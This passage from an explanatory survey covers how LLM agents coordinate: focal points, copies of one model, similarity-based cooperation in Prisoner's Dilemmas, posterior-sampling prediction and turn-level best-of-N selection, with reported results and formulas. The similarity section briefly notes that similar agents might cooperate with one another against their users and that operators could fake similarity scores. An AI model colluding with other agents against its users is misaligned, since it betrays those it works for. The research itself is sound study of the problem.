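Failures fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. But every episode in this table paired a model with a copy of itself, which is not the situation the definition is meant for. A smaller test provides better evidence. Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played Cat and Dog in all 16 combinations, with five games each. Without the definition, average scores ranged from −1 to 7. With it, every combination scored exactly 5. With worked examples of good coordination from three other games instead, average scores again ranged from −1 to 7. However, the definition's ban on arbitrary signals fits Cat and Dog unusually well.

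### What caution costs

In the ten-round signalling game, Alice can reveal the right answer every time for a total of 50, but two agents can do much better by forming a convention as they play. For the version with scrambled signals, Gemini 3 Pro planned for Alice to signal from the start and Bob to bail in the first round for 0.5. Bob sees the right answer at the end of that round and learns what the signal meant, so they can score 10 in each of the remaining nine rounds, for a total of 90.5. In the ordinary version, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 without the definition, but both scored exactly 50 with it. The definition eliminated their occasional failures but cut Grok's score almost in half, because the agents treated every signal as suspect even when they had time to learn its meaning.

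In Brittle Bridge, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both are on it for more than one turn in a row, so one has to go first. Either could lead, so any choice of leader is arbitrary under the definition. With the definition in their prompts, copies of Grok tended to wait for each other, and their failure rate doubled. Their average score still improved from −150 to −16, because waiting loses one point per turn and a collapse loses 1,000. A developer who cares most about preventing disasters might accept this tradeoff. Hayler and colleagues also prefer too little coordination to reliance on brittle conventions.

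The definition helps least when every option is arbitrary. Two agents choosing between JSON and CSV, as in the first section, have no wall to remove, and both formats fail the check. The agents can still succeed if one option stands out to both.

### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling called an option that stands out to everyone a focal point. If two people win a prize for naming the same number from 1 to 100, only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs of answers win. People often succeed by choosing 1, 50 or 100.

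In Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, more than 20 models answered questions from an earlier experiment with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. There were 14 questions for each city. Each model saw every question 90 times, with the options in three random orders. To measure agreement, the study uses the probability that two randomly chosen answers match. If mⱼ of n participants choose option j, this is

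CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Multiplying by the number of options gives a normalised index. With five options, random choice scores about 1 and complete agreement scores 5. These are the results when the instructions asked participants to match a partner:

| Questions and prompt | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, plain | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Amsterdam, with culture | 1.85 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
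| Nottingham, plain | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| Nottingham, with culture | 2.18 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

The "culture" prompt told the model that it and its partner were from the city in question. This pointed all the models to the same population, so it worked as a small shared principle. The table compares answers within one family of models, which makes agreement easier. When Aharon and colleagues pooled Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's open-weight models, people clearly did better on the plain Nottingham questions.

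Models can also agree with one another on an option that people would not choose. When asked to pick the same option as a partner from Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, most people chose Florida. The models tended to pick the first option listed, which fails if their partner sees a different order. When prompted to pick the odd one out, they chose Ontario, the only Canadian option, and matched one another about as often as people did (2.86 against 2.88 for people). A person who chose Florida would still have failed to match them. On a question about prizes, people chose "win money", while models given the same prompt chose "win nothing".

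More reasoning did not improve matching. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then took the first option anyway. Given a list of years that included 2000, which people tended to choose, some models picked 1979 because it was the only prime number. A focal point depends on what each participant finds salient, so two participants who rank the options differently may not find that the same one stands out.

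### Copies of one model

Copies of the same model should find it easier to coordinate on a salient option, since whatever stands out to one is likely to stand out to the other. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 13 models in about 53,000 one-round games without communication. The researchers showed each agent the payoffs, told it that the others ran the same model, and asked it to maximise its own reward. They also rotated the action labels so that a habit of picking the first option wouldn't count as coordination.

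A game's score compares the agents' total payoff a with three benchmarks: N, the total at the worst equilibrium in which all agents use the same strategy; O, the best possible total; and W, the worst:

s = (a − N) / (O − N) if a ≥ N, and s = (a − N) / (N − W) otherwise.

Suppose the agents get payoffs of 3 and 2 if both choose A, 2 and 3 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. If both randomise as the equilibrium requires, each has an expected payoff of 1.2, so N is 2.4. If both choose A, they get 5 in total and score 1. If each chooses the option with its own higher payoff, they get nothing and score −1.

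Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best possible total in five of seven types of two-player game, and GPT-5.6 Luna reached or came close to it in four. Most of the 11 open-weight models made smaller gains, and size did not predict success. Results depended more on whether the agents had to choose the same action or different ones. Three of Google's Gemma models did well when the agents had to match but scored below −0.5 when they had to differ. This fits the calculation by Yuan and colleagues in the previous section, in which two agents with identical contexts often pick the same target.

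Sinishaw and colleagues also put four to six agents into two teams, using only the open-weight models to save money, and these larger groups did much worse. A few models still beat the equilibrium in most games when there were two actions to choose from, but nearly all fell below it when there were three. Every agent knew it was playing with copies, so the experiment doesn't show how much this knowledge contributed. Beating the worst equilibrium is also a weak test in matching games, where the better equilibria have far higher payoffs.

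### Telling agents how similar they are

Real-world agents are more often similar than identical. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave agents a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player social dilemma of the kind shown in the first section. The case for choosing selfishly depends on the other agent's choice being fixed, but a similar agent's choice may not be independent. An agent that expects its partner to reason as it does may conclude that both will cooperate or neither will.

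The experiment covered nine models, with ten samples per decision. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six models never cooperated at a similarity score of 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of cases at a score of 80%, then less and less as the score rose further.

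To describe this reasoning, Kundu and colleagues define a similarity equilibrium. Let b be the probability that the other agent switches strategy whenever this one does. A shared strategy s is an equilibrium if, for every alternative s′,

u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, b·s′ + (1 − b)·s).

At b = 0 this is a Nash equilibrium, and at b = 1 the agents must play the best strategy they can share. In the search-service dilemma from the first section, each agent gets 3 if both show restraint. An agent considering sending more would get 1 if the other did the same and 4 if not, so it expects 4 − 3b. Restraint is therefore stable when b is at least one third. With the payoffs in the study, full cooperation is the only such equilibrium when b exceeds one half.

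The paper also proves that in symmetric games with n agents, an agent's payoff at a similarity equilibrium is at most R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) below what it would get from any other shared strategy, where R is the gap between its best and worst possible payoffs. With b = 0.9, this bound is 10% of R for two agents and 34% for five. The proof assumes that all agents reason in this way and that the scores are correct. For intermediate values of b, an equilibrium may not exist.

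Both assumptions are doubtful in practice. Under causal decision theory, a standard account of rational choice, an agent should ignore the correlation because its own choice does not cause the other agent's. GPT 5.4 mini often reasoned this way. Models also relied too readily on the score. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated on the basis of scores that the prompt attributed to random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored such scores, but cooperated in about 25% and 67% of cases, respectively, when the score reached 100%.

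Results depended heavily on which existing test the researchers used to calculate real scores from the models' answers. With scores based on moral dilemmas or personality questions, the models recovered about 72% of the best possible welfare. With scores based on very hard exam questions, they almost always defected. A dishonest operator could exploit the system by inventing a high score. Even honest scores carry a risk, because similar agents may cooperate with one another against their users.

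### Why the tests disagree about copies

Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy made it worse at Cat and Dog, yet copies did well in many of the games in Sinishaw and colleagues' study, and high similarity scores made most models cooperate. The games differ in whether the copies have the same role. In a matching game or a Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents are in the same position and the same action is right for both, so an agent can predict its partner by considering what it would do itself. In Cat and Dog, the copies have different roles and read different prompts. Alice must turn an animal into a signal, and Bob must turn the signal back into an animal. Sharing weights helps only if the model associates the same signal with the same animal in both roles. Gemini 3 Pro did this and coordinated well with itself, while GPT-5.2 sent a meaningless signal.

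The studies also measure success differently. Cat and Dog has a safe option worth 5, which an agent is tempted to give up when it learns that its partner is a copy. Sinishaw and colleagues instead compare agents with an equilibrium that can involve frequent mismatches, so the same unreliable habit could count as a failure in one study and a success in the other. To find out whether copies of a model will coordinate, a developer has to test them in the roles they will actually have.

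### Adoption and interpretation

A shared principle works reliably only if developers adopt it and their models interpret it the same way. If only one player in Cat and Dog adopts the definition, the payoff depends on which one. An Alice who follows it removes the wall and secures 5 with any Bob who can name the animal in front of him. But if an unknown Alice sends a signal, a Bob who follows the definition can only bail, which earns 0.5. In such a game, nobody gains by abandoning a principle that everyone else follows, but somebody has to publish one, and each developer has to trust that the others have adopted it.

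It is harder to get agents to interpret the definition the same way. The handwritten version requires them to judge whether a convention is arbitrary or essential, and two models may judge the same action differently. They may also use conventions of their own. In a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, Gemini 3 Pro gave a hint that pointed to both a useful card and a useless one. GPT-5.2 assumed that a cooperative partner would hint only at playable cards, so it played the useless one and lost the game for both. Many human players follow a similar rule, but these two agents had never agreed on it. Neither version of the definition improved the models' Hanabi scores.

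Developers can instead write down the convention itself. Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents a set of Hanabi conventions that human players use, and the programs the agents wrote did better than earlier zero-shot methods when paired with a bot that follows the same conventions. Written conventions like these leave less to interpretation, but they cover only one game. A general rule such as "pair the options in alphabetical order" covers many more, though it can fail when the agents read their task in different languages. An English-speaking agent would put "cat" before "dog", while a German-speaking one would put *Hund* (dog) before *Katze* (cat).

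## Predicting the other agents before acting

A written convention fails if some developers do not adopt it. Agents that meet repeatedly can instead watch what the others do, predict what they will do next and adjust. An agent can predict a partner's single move or its whole strategy, and the choice greatly affects what the group can achieve.

### Predicting one move

The simplest method is a prompting technique called social chain-of-thought. In each round, the model predicts the other player's next move, then chooses its own. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tried it with GPT-4 in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the model had the payoffs and all earlier moves in its context.

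In one of these games, the Battle of the Sexes, one player prefers football and the other prefers ballet. If both choose the same option, the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If their choices differ, they get nothing. People often solve this game by taking turns, so the researchers paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the options. GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in every round and matched the program only half the time, even though it could predict the program's moves. When it had to state a prediction before choosing, it began taking turns from round 6, according to the 2023 preprint of the study. With human partners, having GPT-4 predict first led to more successful coordination and more joint cooperation, and participants more often believed that they were playing with a person.

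However, accurate prediction does not make an agent cooperative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated again with a partner that had defected only in the first round. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which earned it the most points. It resumed cooperating when told that other players sometimes make mistakes.

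GPT-4 is an old model, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In the fishery experiments by Yuan and colleagues, prompting agents to predict the others' actions and respond to them barely made the fish stock last longer. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games about cooperation and punishment. The reasoning models cooperated less, and in repeated play, groups with more of them earned less in total.

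### Guessing a whole strategy

To predict how a partner will react later, an agent needs to know the partner's strategy, not just its next move. In a repeated game, a strategy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every possible history. One example is "cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever". An agent that expects its partner to follow this rule can work out that defecting now will reduce its payoffs in later rounds.

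Posterior-sampling best response, which Kang (2026) analyses in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, is a method for reasoning about such rules. The agent starts with a list of strategies that its partner might be using and a probability for each. In every round, it does the following:

1. It updates the probabilities using the history h. A strategy g gains weight if it made the partner's actual moves likely: p(g | h) ∝ p(g) × g(a₁) × g(a₂) × …, where g(aₜ) is the probability that g gave to the partner's move in round t.
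2. It draws one strategy at random according to these probabilities.
3. It evaluates its own possible plans for the rest of the game against that strategy and selects the best.
4. It plays the first action of the plan, observes what everyone did, and repeats the process.

In step 3, a plan's value is (1 − δ) times the sum of its payoffs, with the payoff k rounds ahead multiplied by δᵏ. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures the agent's patience. Multiplying by (1 − δ) turns the sum into a weighted average, so the value stays between 0 and 1 if every payoff does. In Kang's implementation, the language model reads the history and names one strategy from the list, and the software then simulates several plans against that strategy.

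An ideal reasoner would weigh all the strategies at once instead of betting on one. Kang cites research suggesting that language models behave more like samplers, and proves that the loss is limited. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the sampled plan is worth at most

1 − Σ p(g)²

less than the best plan against the whole mixture. This is the probability that two independent draws would produce different strategies. With probabilities of 90% and 10% on two strategies, the loss is at most 0.18. With 99% and 1%, it is at most 0.02.

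### The convergence theorem

Kang's main theorem says that if all agents learn to predict the path of play and eventually respond almost optimally to their predictions, their behaviour will approach a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. More precisely, let μₜ be the probability distribution over future play that the agents produce from round t onwards, and let μₜ(e) be the distribution that another set of strategies e would produce. For every ε > 0,

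Pr[ ∃T such that for all t ≥ T, some ε-Nash equilibrium e has d(μₜ, μₜ(e)) ≤ ε ] = 1.

In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain more than ε by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. The distance d compares the two distributions and gives less weight to differences further in the future. A corollary applies the theorem to posterior sampling, provided that every agent uses the method, carries out the plans it selects, and meets several other conditions.

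The first condition is that each agent's list includes the strategy its partner is using, with a starting probability above zero. Economists call this a grain of truth. If the partner takes turns and the list contains only fixed choices, the agent will not identify the partner's strategy, however much evidence it sees.

The history must also distinguish strategies that call for different responses. Suppose a partner has cooperated in every round. It may be a conditional cooperator that would punish a defection forever, or it may cooperate whatever happens. An agent can't tell which as long as both keep cooperating, but the best response is to cooperate with the first kind of partner and exploit the second. An agent that keeps 5% of its belief on the second possibility and draws a new guess each round has a 64% chance of trying to exploit its partner within 20 rounds (1 − 0.95²⁰). Kang avoids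 this problem in the test games by leaving such lookalikes off the lists of strategies for which the proof is checked. A longer, more realistic list could easily bring the problem back.

The theorem also excludes MM\* games, which are defined by two numbers for each agent. φᵢ is the payoff agent i can still get by responding as well as it can when the others try to minimize that payoff. Φᵢ is the most it can guarantee itself by committing to one fixed action when the others then choose their own best responses. A game is MM\* if Φᵢ < φᵢ for every agent, which means that being predictable hurts everyone. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, φᵢ is ½ and Φᵢ is 0, so the theorem does not apply. In an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma the two numbers are equal, so the theorem applies.

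Finally, every agent must see every action, and play must have no last round. The five agents sharing the search service fail the first requirement if they learn only the total load. They could still forecast the total, for example by averaging past demand, but they could not identify which agent is following which strategy. If both players know which round is last, they defect in it because nobody can punish them afterwards. This removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

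Kang proves a weaker result for agents that predict only the next move. Under similar learning conditions, these agents eventually play a Nash equilibrium of a single round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection, so the theorem guarantees a bad outcome. For social chain-of-thought, the proof also requires every agent to choose deterministically, because a single predicted move cannot represent a partner that randomises.

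### A test in five games

Kang tested the two kinds of prediction with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open-weight model, playing against a copy of itself. The games included the Battle of the Sexes, the Prisoner's Dilemma, and games in which shops decide when to run promotions, a helper faces a recipient who can work or shirk, or a seller can deliver good or bad quality. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds and from then on had a 75% chance of continuing after each round. Kang ran each version 20 times and scored rounds 190 to 200.

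The first measure counted actions as successful if they fit either a single-round equilibrium or a chosen cooperative pattern. Social chain-of-thought and posterior sampling both reached 100% in all five games. Even the plain model with its reasoning turned off reached 100% in four, falling short only in the game about quality. But this measure treats mutual defection and mutual cooperation as equally successful, so a high score is only weak evidence of high welfare.

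For the second measure, the prompt described a particular cooperative strategy and told the agents to expect it from each other. Kang then counted how often both followed the cooperative pattern, first with the payoffs in the prompt and then with agents learning them from noisy private scores:

| Game | One move ahead, payoffs known | Posterior sampling, payoffs known | One move ahead, payoffs hidden | Posterior sampling, payoffs hidden |
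|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Sexes | 0% | 100% | 0% | 78.6% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | 99.5% | 15.0% | 72.7% |
| Promotions | 0% | 100% | 3.6% | 75.9% |
| Helper and recipient | 0% | 99.5% | 4.5% | 79.1% |
| Seller and buyer | 0% | 100% | 5.0% | 75.0% |

Planning ahead made a difference, since the model and the information were the same in both conditions. The results do not show that agents would find cooperation by themselves, because Kang told them what to expect, which removed the hardest part of the problem. Kang describes the test as one of carrying out a cooperative strategy given favourable beliefs. Both players were also copies of one model using the same method, so the test provides little evidence of how either method would do with an unfamiliar partner.

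### Many equilibria in repeated play

The prompt had to select a strategy because repeated games usually have many equilibria. For example, in one repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent receives 3 for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Permanent defection by both agents is an equilibrium no matter how patient they are, because an agent that cooperates with a permanent defector only lowers its own payoff.

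Now suppose that both agents cooperate until one defects and then defect forever. Leaving out the factor 1 − δ, which does not affect the comparison, an agent that keeps cooperating receives

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ).

If it defects now, it gets 3 once and 1 in every later round:

3 + δ + δ² + … = 3 + δ / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, or

δ ≥ ½.

If δ is the chance that the game continues after each round, this threshold of one half corresponds to an average length of two rounds. Punishment need not last forever. If both agents defect for three rounds after a defection and then return to cooperation, the condition with the same payoffs is δ + δ² + δ³ ≥ 1, so δ must be at least about 0.54, slightly higher than under permanent punishment. The threshold also depends on the payoffs. With permanent punishment, it is one third for the search-service dilemma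 in the first section, where holding back together gave each agent 3 and exploiting the other gave 4.

Above these thresholds, permanent defection and conditional cooperation are both equilibria. The theorem does not establish which one the agents will reach, and the outcome can depend on their starting beliefs and early luck. Suppose δ is 0.9, and each agent is 90% sure that the other is a conditional cooperator and 10% sure that it always defects. An agent that weighed both possibilities would cooperate, even if it were only 12% sure that the other was a conditional cooperator. An agent that samples one possibility from its beliefs has a 10% chance of drawing "always defects" and defecting immediately.

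In 19% of pairs (1 − 0.9²), at least one of the two agents defects in the first round. If only one defects, its partner concludes that it faces a permanent defector and starts defecting too. The first agent now knows that its partner was willing to cooperate, but expects to be punished forever, so it has no reason to cooperate. In the other 81% of pairs, both agents cooperate in the first round, rule out permanent defection and keep cooperating. Every pair reaches an equilibrium, but those that end up defecting earn half as much per round as the rest.

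The theorem also gives no estimate of how long convergence takes. The round T is finite, but it may come after the agents have finished their work. Welfare isn't part of the theorem either, so a designer who wants a good equilibrium has to steer the agents towards it, for example with a prompt like Kang's or an agreement between the agents. Experiments are needed to find out whether language models cooperate more when they expect to meet again.

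### Replanning after a surprise

Methods for practical tasks usually aim for less than an equilibrium. In the cooking game Overcooked, two players share a kitchen and a score, so the main difficulty is dividing up the work. An agent may commit to a job such as washing plates and keep at it even after its partner starts washing them too.

Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, deal with this by having the agent replan when its partner behaves unexpectedly. The agent keeps a probability for each job its partner might be doing and updates it from the partner's visible movements, much as in step 1 of posterior sampling. Before each update, it checks how probable the latest movements are under its current best guess. If that probability falls below a threshold, the agent stops what it is doing and prompts the language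 model for a new plan. To avoid reacting to every odd step, it replans only if it had been confident in a stable guess and has not just replanned.

These are the results for one kitchen, called Open, with partners that preferred plating and washing:

| When the agent replans | Average reward | Replans per episode |
|---|---|---|
| When the partner contradicts the guess | 1,533 | 2 |
| Every ten steps | 1,490 | 43 |
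| When the partner finishes a job or holds a relevant item | 1,510 | 169 |
| When a second language model advises it | 1,480 | 119 |

The rewards are too close to show which method is better, since individual results varied by several hundred points. The selective agent's advantage is that it makes fewer calls to the model. Replanning more often can still be worth the extra calls. In the same kitchen, with partners that preferred chopping and cooking, the agent scored 515 when it replanned every ten steps and 337 when it replanned selectively. In a kitchen where neither player can finish a dish alone, the agent scored almost nothing with any of these triggers. Agents trained specifically for the game did better in most settings, and Goel and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the language model's planning.

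### Simulating the rest of the game

Another approach, which takes more computation, is to simulate the consequences of every action before choosing one. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning*, use two instances of a language model as a simulator for Overcooked. One predicts the partner's next action, and the other predicts the next state of the kitchen and the reward. Both receive relevant examples from earlier play, so their predictions can improve without changes to their weights.

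For each action available to it, the agent simulates ten possible futures up to the end of the episode, choosing its own later moves at random. It scores the action by the best of these futures,

Q(s, a) = max over simulations of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where s is the current state, rₖ is the predicted reward k steps ahead and γ is a discount factor. It then takes the action with the highest score, adds what really happened to its stock of examples and starts again.

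With a model of only 7 billion parameters, the agent generally outperformed both other language model agents and agents trained for the game when paired with unfamiliar partners, including programs designed to imitate human players. The partner model predicted only 50% to 62% of the partners' actions correctly, but returns fell sharply when the researchers replaced it with random guesses, which were right about 17% of the time. At 60% accuracy, the chance of predicting five moves in a row would be only about 8%, so most simulated futures probably get some moves wrong. They may still show which action is better if many of the errors do not affect the comparison.

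Returns generally rose as the number of simulations increased from 1 to 20, but so did the amount of computation. Each simulated step takes two model calls, so ten simulations of 100 steps require 2,000 calls for a single candidate action. Scoring an action by its best simulated outcome is also risky outside a fully cooperative game. For example, an agent sharing the search service would judge a large request by the one simulation in which the other agents happened to limit theirs. Jing and colleagues tested only two players with a common score and left larger groups and conflicting interests to future work.

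### Writing strategies against one another

Agents with conflicting interests can also prepare before they act. In fictitious play, a method from 1951, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of what the others have done so far. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play*, apply it to strategies written in ordinary language:

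1. A language model writes an initial strategy for each participant.
2. It summarises all the strategies written so far for each participant.
3. For each participant, it writes a new strategy that does as well as possible against the summaries of the others.
4. After several rounds of steps 2 and 3, it summarises each participant's strategies into a final version to use in the real game.

All of this happens in simulation, so the agent can look for weaknesses in its strategy before a real opponent finds them. Shen and colleagues ran four rounds with a Qwen model in 13 scenarios, from tic-tac-toe to price negotiations. The final strategies had an average payoff of 0.533 against those produced by eight other methods, slightly above the 0.527 for prompting the model to reason directly about the opponent. The advantage was larger when an attacker had ten rounds to adapt to a fixed strategy. The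 lowest payoff in those rounds averaged 0.421, compared with 0.369 for direct reasoning.

Both scores measure how well a strategy serves its owner, which can be very different from how well it serves the group. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a variant that responded only to the latest strategies scored 0.899 against the other methods, while the full version scored 0.500. The variant had quickly turned to permanent defection, which scores well against opponents that cooperate but would lead to lasting mutual defection if everyone used it. Shen and colleagues leave open how quickly the written strategies approach an equilibrium, and which one they reach if there are several.

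### Where prediction breaks down

A partner that is also learning is harder to predict than one with fixed habits. In the file-format game from the first section, two agents that each respond to the other's last choice keep swapping formats and never match. Responding to the average of past choices does not always help. After the first swap, each agent has seen the other use JSON once and CSV once, so it has no reason to prefer either. If both agents break such ties alphabetically, they both choose CSV and stay there. If both break ties by repeating their own last choice, they mismatch in every round.

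Kang replies that even a learning partner follows a single fixed rule, provided that its starting beliefs and its way of updating them do not change. In principle, another agent can learn that rule. But the theorem applies only if the rule is on the agent's list. A short list with entries such as "always defect" and "take turns" does not include the partner's actual rule, which is to draw guesses about the agent from a list of its own. The partner may behave like one of the simple entries, but only once play has settled. And if a vendor replaces the partner's model halfway through, the earlier history may no longer be a guide to what the partner will do.

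Short histories are a problem even with simple partners. In a ten-round game, GPT-4 needed five rounds before it began taking turns with a program that only alternated. Agents that meet only once have no history and must rely on their starting beliefs, so they face the problem of conventions again.

Models can also make a correct prediction and fail to use it. In *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) distinguish between predicting a partner and adapting to it, and argue that tests of prediction are weak evidence of adaptation. One of their prompts repeats the model's own prediction when asking for its move. In the Open kitchen, Goel and colleagues found that ProAgent, an existing agent, identified its partner's job about as accurately as their own agent (78% against 79%). But when ProAgent's guess was right, it chose or continued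 an unsuitable job 41% of the time, compared with 20% for the agent that could interrupt itself.

Putting the prediction in the prompt was less effective than using it to trigger a new plan. With the partners that preferred plating and washing, average reward was 1,190 when the prediction was only in the prompt, 1,405 when it was only a trigger, and 1,533 when it was both. These differences are small compared with the variation between episodes, but the trigger did better than the prompt in seven of nine settings and tied in one. Kang's implementation also does not rely on the model to act on its prediction, because the software compares the plans and picks the best one.

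## Drafting several actions and choosing one

In the repeated games of the previous section, software simulated several plans and picked the best. Often simulation is impossible because nobody can compute in advance what a message or a computer command will lead to. An agent can still draft several actions and choose among them, which researchers call turn-level best-of-N sampling. At each turn, the model that drafts the actions, called the generator, samples N candidates from the same context. A selector, usually a language model, picks the one that looks most promising, and the surrounding software carries out only that action.

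A selector can choose among finished attempts as well as among single actions. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) uses both methods as baselines, with three candidates each. For finished attempts, the agent does the whole task three times, and the selector compares the final answers, the resulting code or the full records.

Finished attempts give the selector more information, but each needs its own copy of the environment. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent working on a user's own computer has no such copies. Agents that share a live service don't have them either. If each of the five agents ran its task three times to compare the results, the load on the search service would triple, whereas drafts that are never carried out add no load.

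### Scores, pairs and lists

A selector can score each candidate action alone, compare candidates in pairs, or choose from the whole list. In *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), a model trained as a selector scores each action alone by giving several yes-or-no verdicts on it, then picks the action with the highest share of "yes" verdicts. Using several verdicts reduces the effect of a single mistaken one.

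When a model scores each answer separately, the scores often tie. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, and 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. Picking the answer with the top score captured only 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would have brought over a random one. The usual check is the scores' correlation with the reference ratings, and at 0.47 it looked better. But much of that correlation arose because some prompts had worse answers overall, which doesn't help a selector choose among answers to one prompt.

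When GPT-5 compared two answers directly, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the captured improvement rose from 21% to 61%. But choosing between two answers is easier than choosing among four, and Landesberg found that the gain did not always carry over to four.

Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Harness*, compared all three methods on tasks that agents solve by typing commands into a terminal. A small model, TMAX-9B, drafted eight commands per turn and then chose one itself. Without selection, it completed 50.0% of the tasks.

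| Method | Selector calls for N drafts | Calls for N = 8 | Selector output per attempt | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose from a list | 1 | 1 | 600 tokens | 51.0% |
| Score each alone | N | 8 | 7,000 tokens | slightly above 51.0% |
| Compare all pairs | N(N − 1)/2 | 28 | 125,700 tokens | 54.8% |

Comparing actions in pairs worked best but took about 200 times as much selector output as choosing from a list. The choice of selector mattered more than the method. When GPT-5.6 Sol chose from the list, the same small generator completed 68.0% of the tasks. The generator had already been drafting useful commands but not choosing them.

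A weak selector can lower the completion rate. A smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of the model completed 38.8% of the tasks in a single attempt, but only 34.7% when it chose one of three finished attempts. For TMAX-9B, comparing candidate actions in pairs at each turn helped about as much as choosing among three finished attempts (54.8% and 55.1%), and doing both raised the rate to 61.2%.

### Larger models on terminal tasks

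Bhandari and colleagues tested turn-level selection with larger generators on 89 terminal tasks, with four attempts at each. The selector, either Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, read the whole history and a list of candidate actions, but not the generator's private reasoning. It was told to favour genuine progress and penalise actions that repeated a failed step or submitted the work too early.

| Generator | No selection | N = 4 | N = 8 | Output tokens, compared with no selection |
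|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 47.5% | 52.8% | 55.2% | 5.2 to 8.7 times |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 73.3% | 77.9% | 76.7% | 3.6 to 6.3 times |

The pass rates with selection are averages over the two selectors. Each rate is based on about 700 attempts, so K2-Horizon's drop from 77.9% to 76.7% could easily be chance. Drafting two actions worked hardly better than drafting one.

Selection also reduced the number of turns per attempt by 40% to 50%. The selectors tended to choose edits and tests over further reading, and they rejected many repeats of failed commands. However, each turn took longer, and the share of Qwen's attempts that ran into the eight-hour time limit rose from 2.0% to 4.4%. The token counts also exclude the selector's input, which is the entire history at every turn.

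The main weakness of this evidence is that both selectors were stronger than the generators. Kimi-K3 scored about 88% on the same tasks in public tests, although with different agent software. An owner who can afford Kimi-K3 as a selector might therefore get better results by letting it act directly. The gains are smaller when a model judges its own drafts. Kang and colleagues tried seven other combinations of model, software and task set, in which self-selection by comparing pairs added 0 to 5.6 percentage points.

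### The improvement condition

Bhandari and colleagues also prove when selection is sure to help. Let π be the generator's ordinary behaviour. The advantage A(s, a) of an action a in situation s is how much better the agent does by taking a now and following π afterwards than by following π throughout. Selection does at least as well as no selection if

E[A(s, a)] ≥ 0,

where the average runs over the situations that the selecting agent reaches and the actions it selects there. The selector can therefore make some bad choices, as long as the good ones make up for them.

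The proof assumes that the environment responds to each action as it did before. For an agent in a group, the environment includes the other agents, and they may be changing their behaviour too. Suppose two agents share a busy server while an identical one stands empty. An agent finishes six tasks an hour if it has a server to itself and three if it shares one, and moving takes as long as one task. These are the tasks that each finishes in the next hour:

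| | Second stays | Second moves |
|---|---|---|
| **First stays** | 3, 3 | 6, 5 |
| **First moves** | 5, 6 | 2, 2 |

Both agents have stayed put so far, so each selector compares 3 for staying with 5 for moving. The advantage of 2 satisfies the condition for each agent separately. But both agents move, and each finishes only two tasks. An hour later the first server is empty, and they move back because of the same calculation. They keep losing time to moving without ever getting a server to themselves.

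Each selector judged its own agent's options correctly, given what the other agent had been doing. If the agents chose one after the other, the second would see that the first had left, and would stay. They could also randomise. If each moves with probability one third, neither can gain by changing its own probability, and each averages four tasks.

Taking turns doesn't help when the agents' interests conflict, because the condition guarantees an improvement only in whatever the selector scores. If every selector in the search-service dilemma scores only its own agent's progress, better selectors will overload the service more reliably. The score therefore also has to include the group's welfare.

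### Coverage

Even a selector with the right score can choose only from what the generator drafts. Suppose each draft is cooperative, meaning that it asks for no more than four requests, with independent probability p. The chance that all n agents have at least one cooperative draft is

[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]ⁿ.

For p = 0.2 and five agents, this gives:

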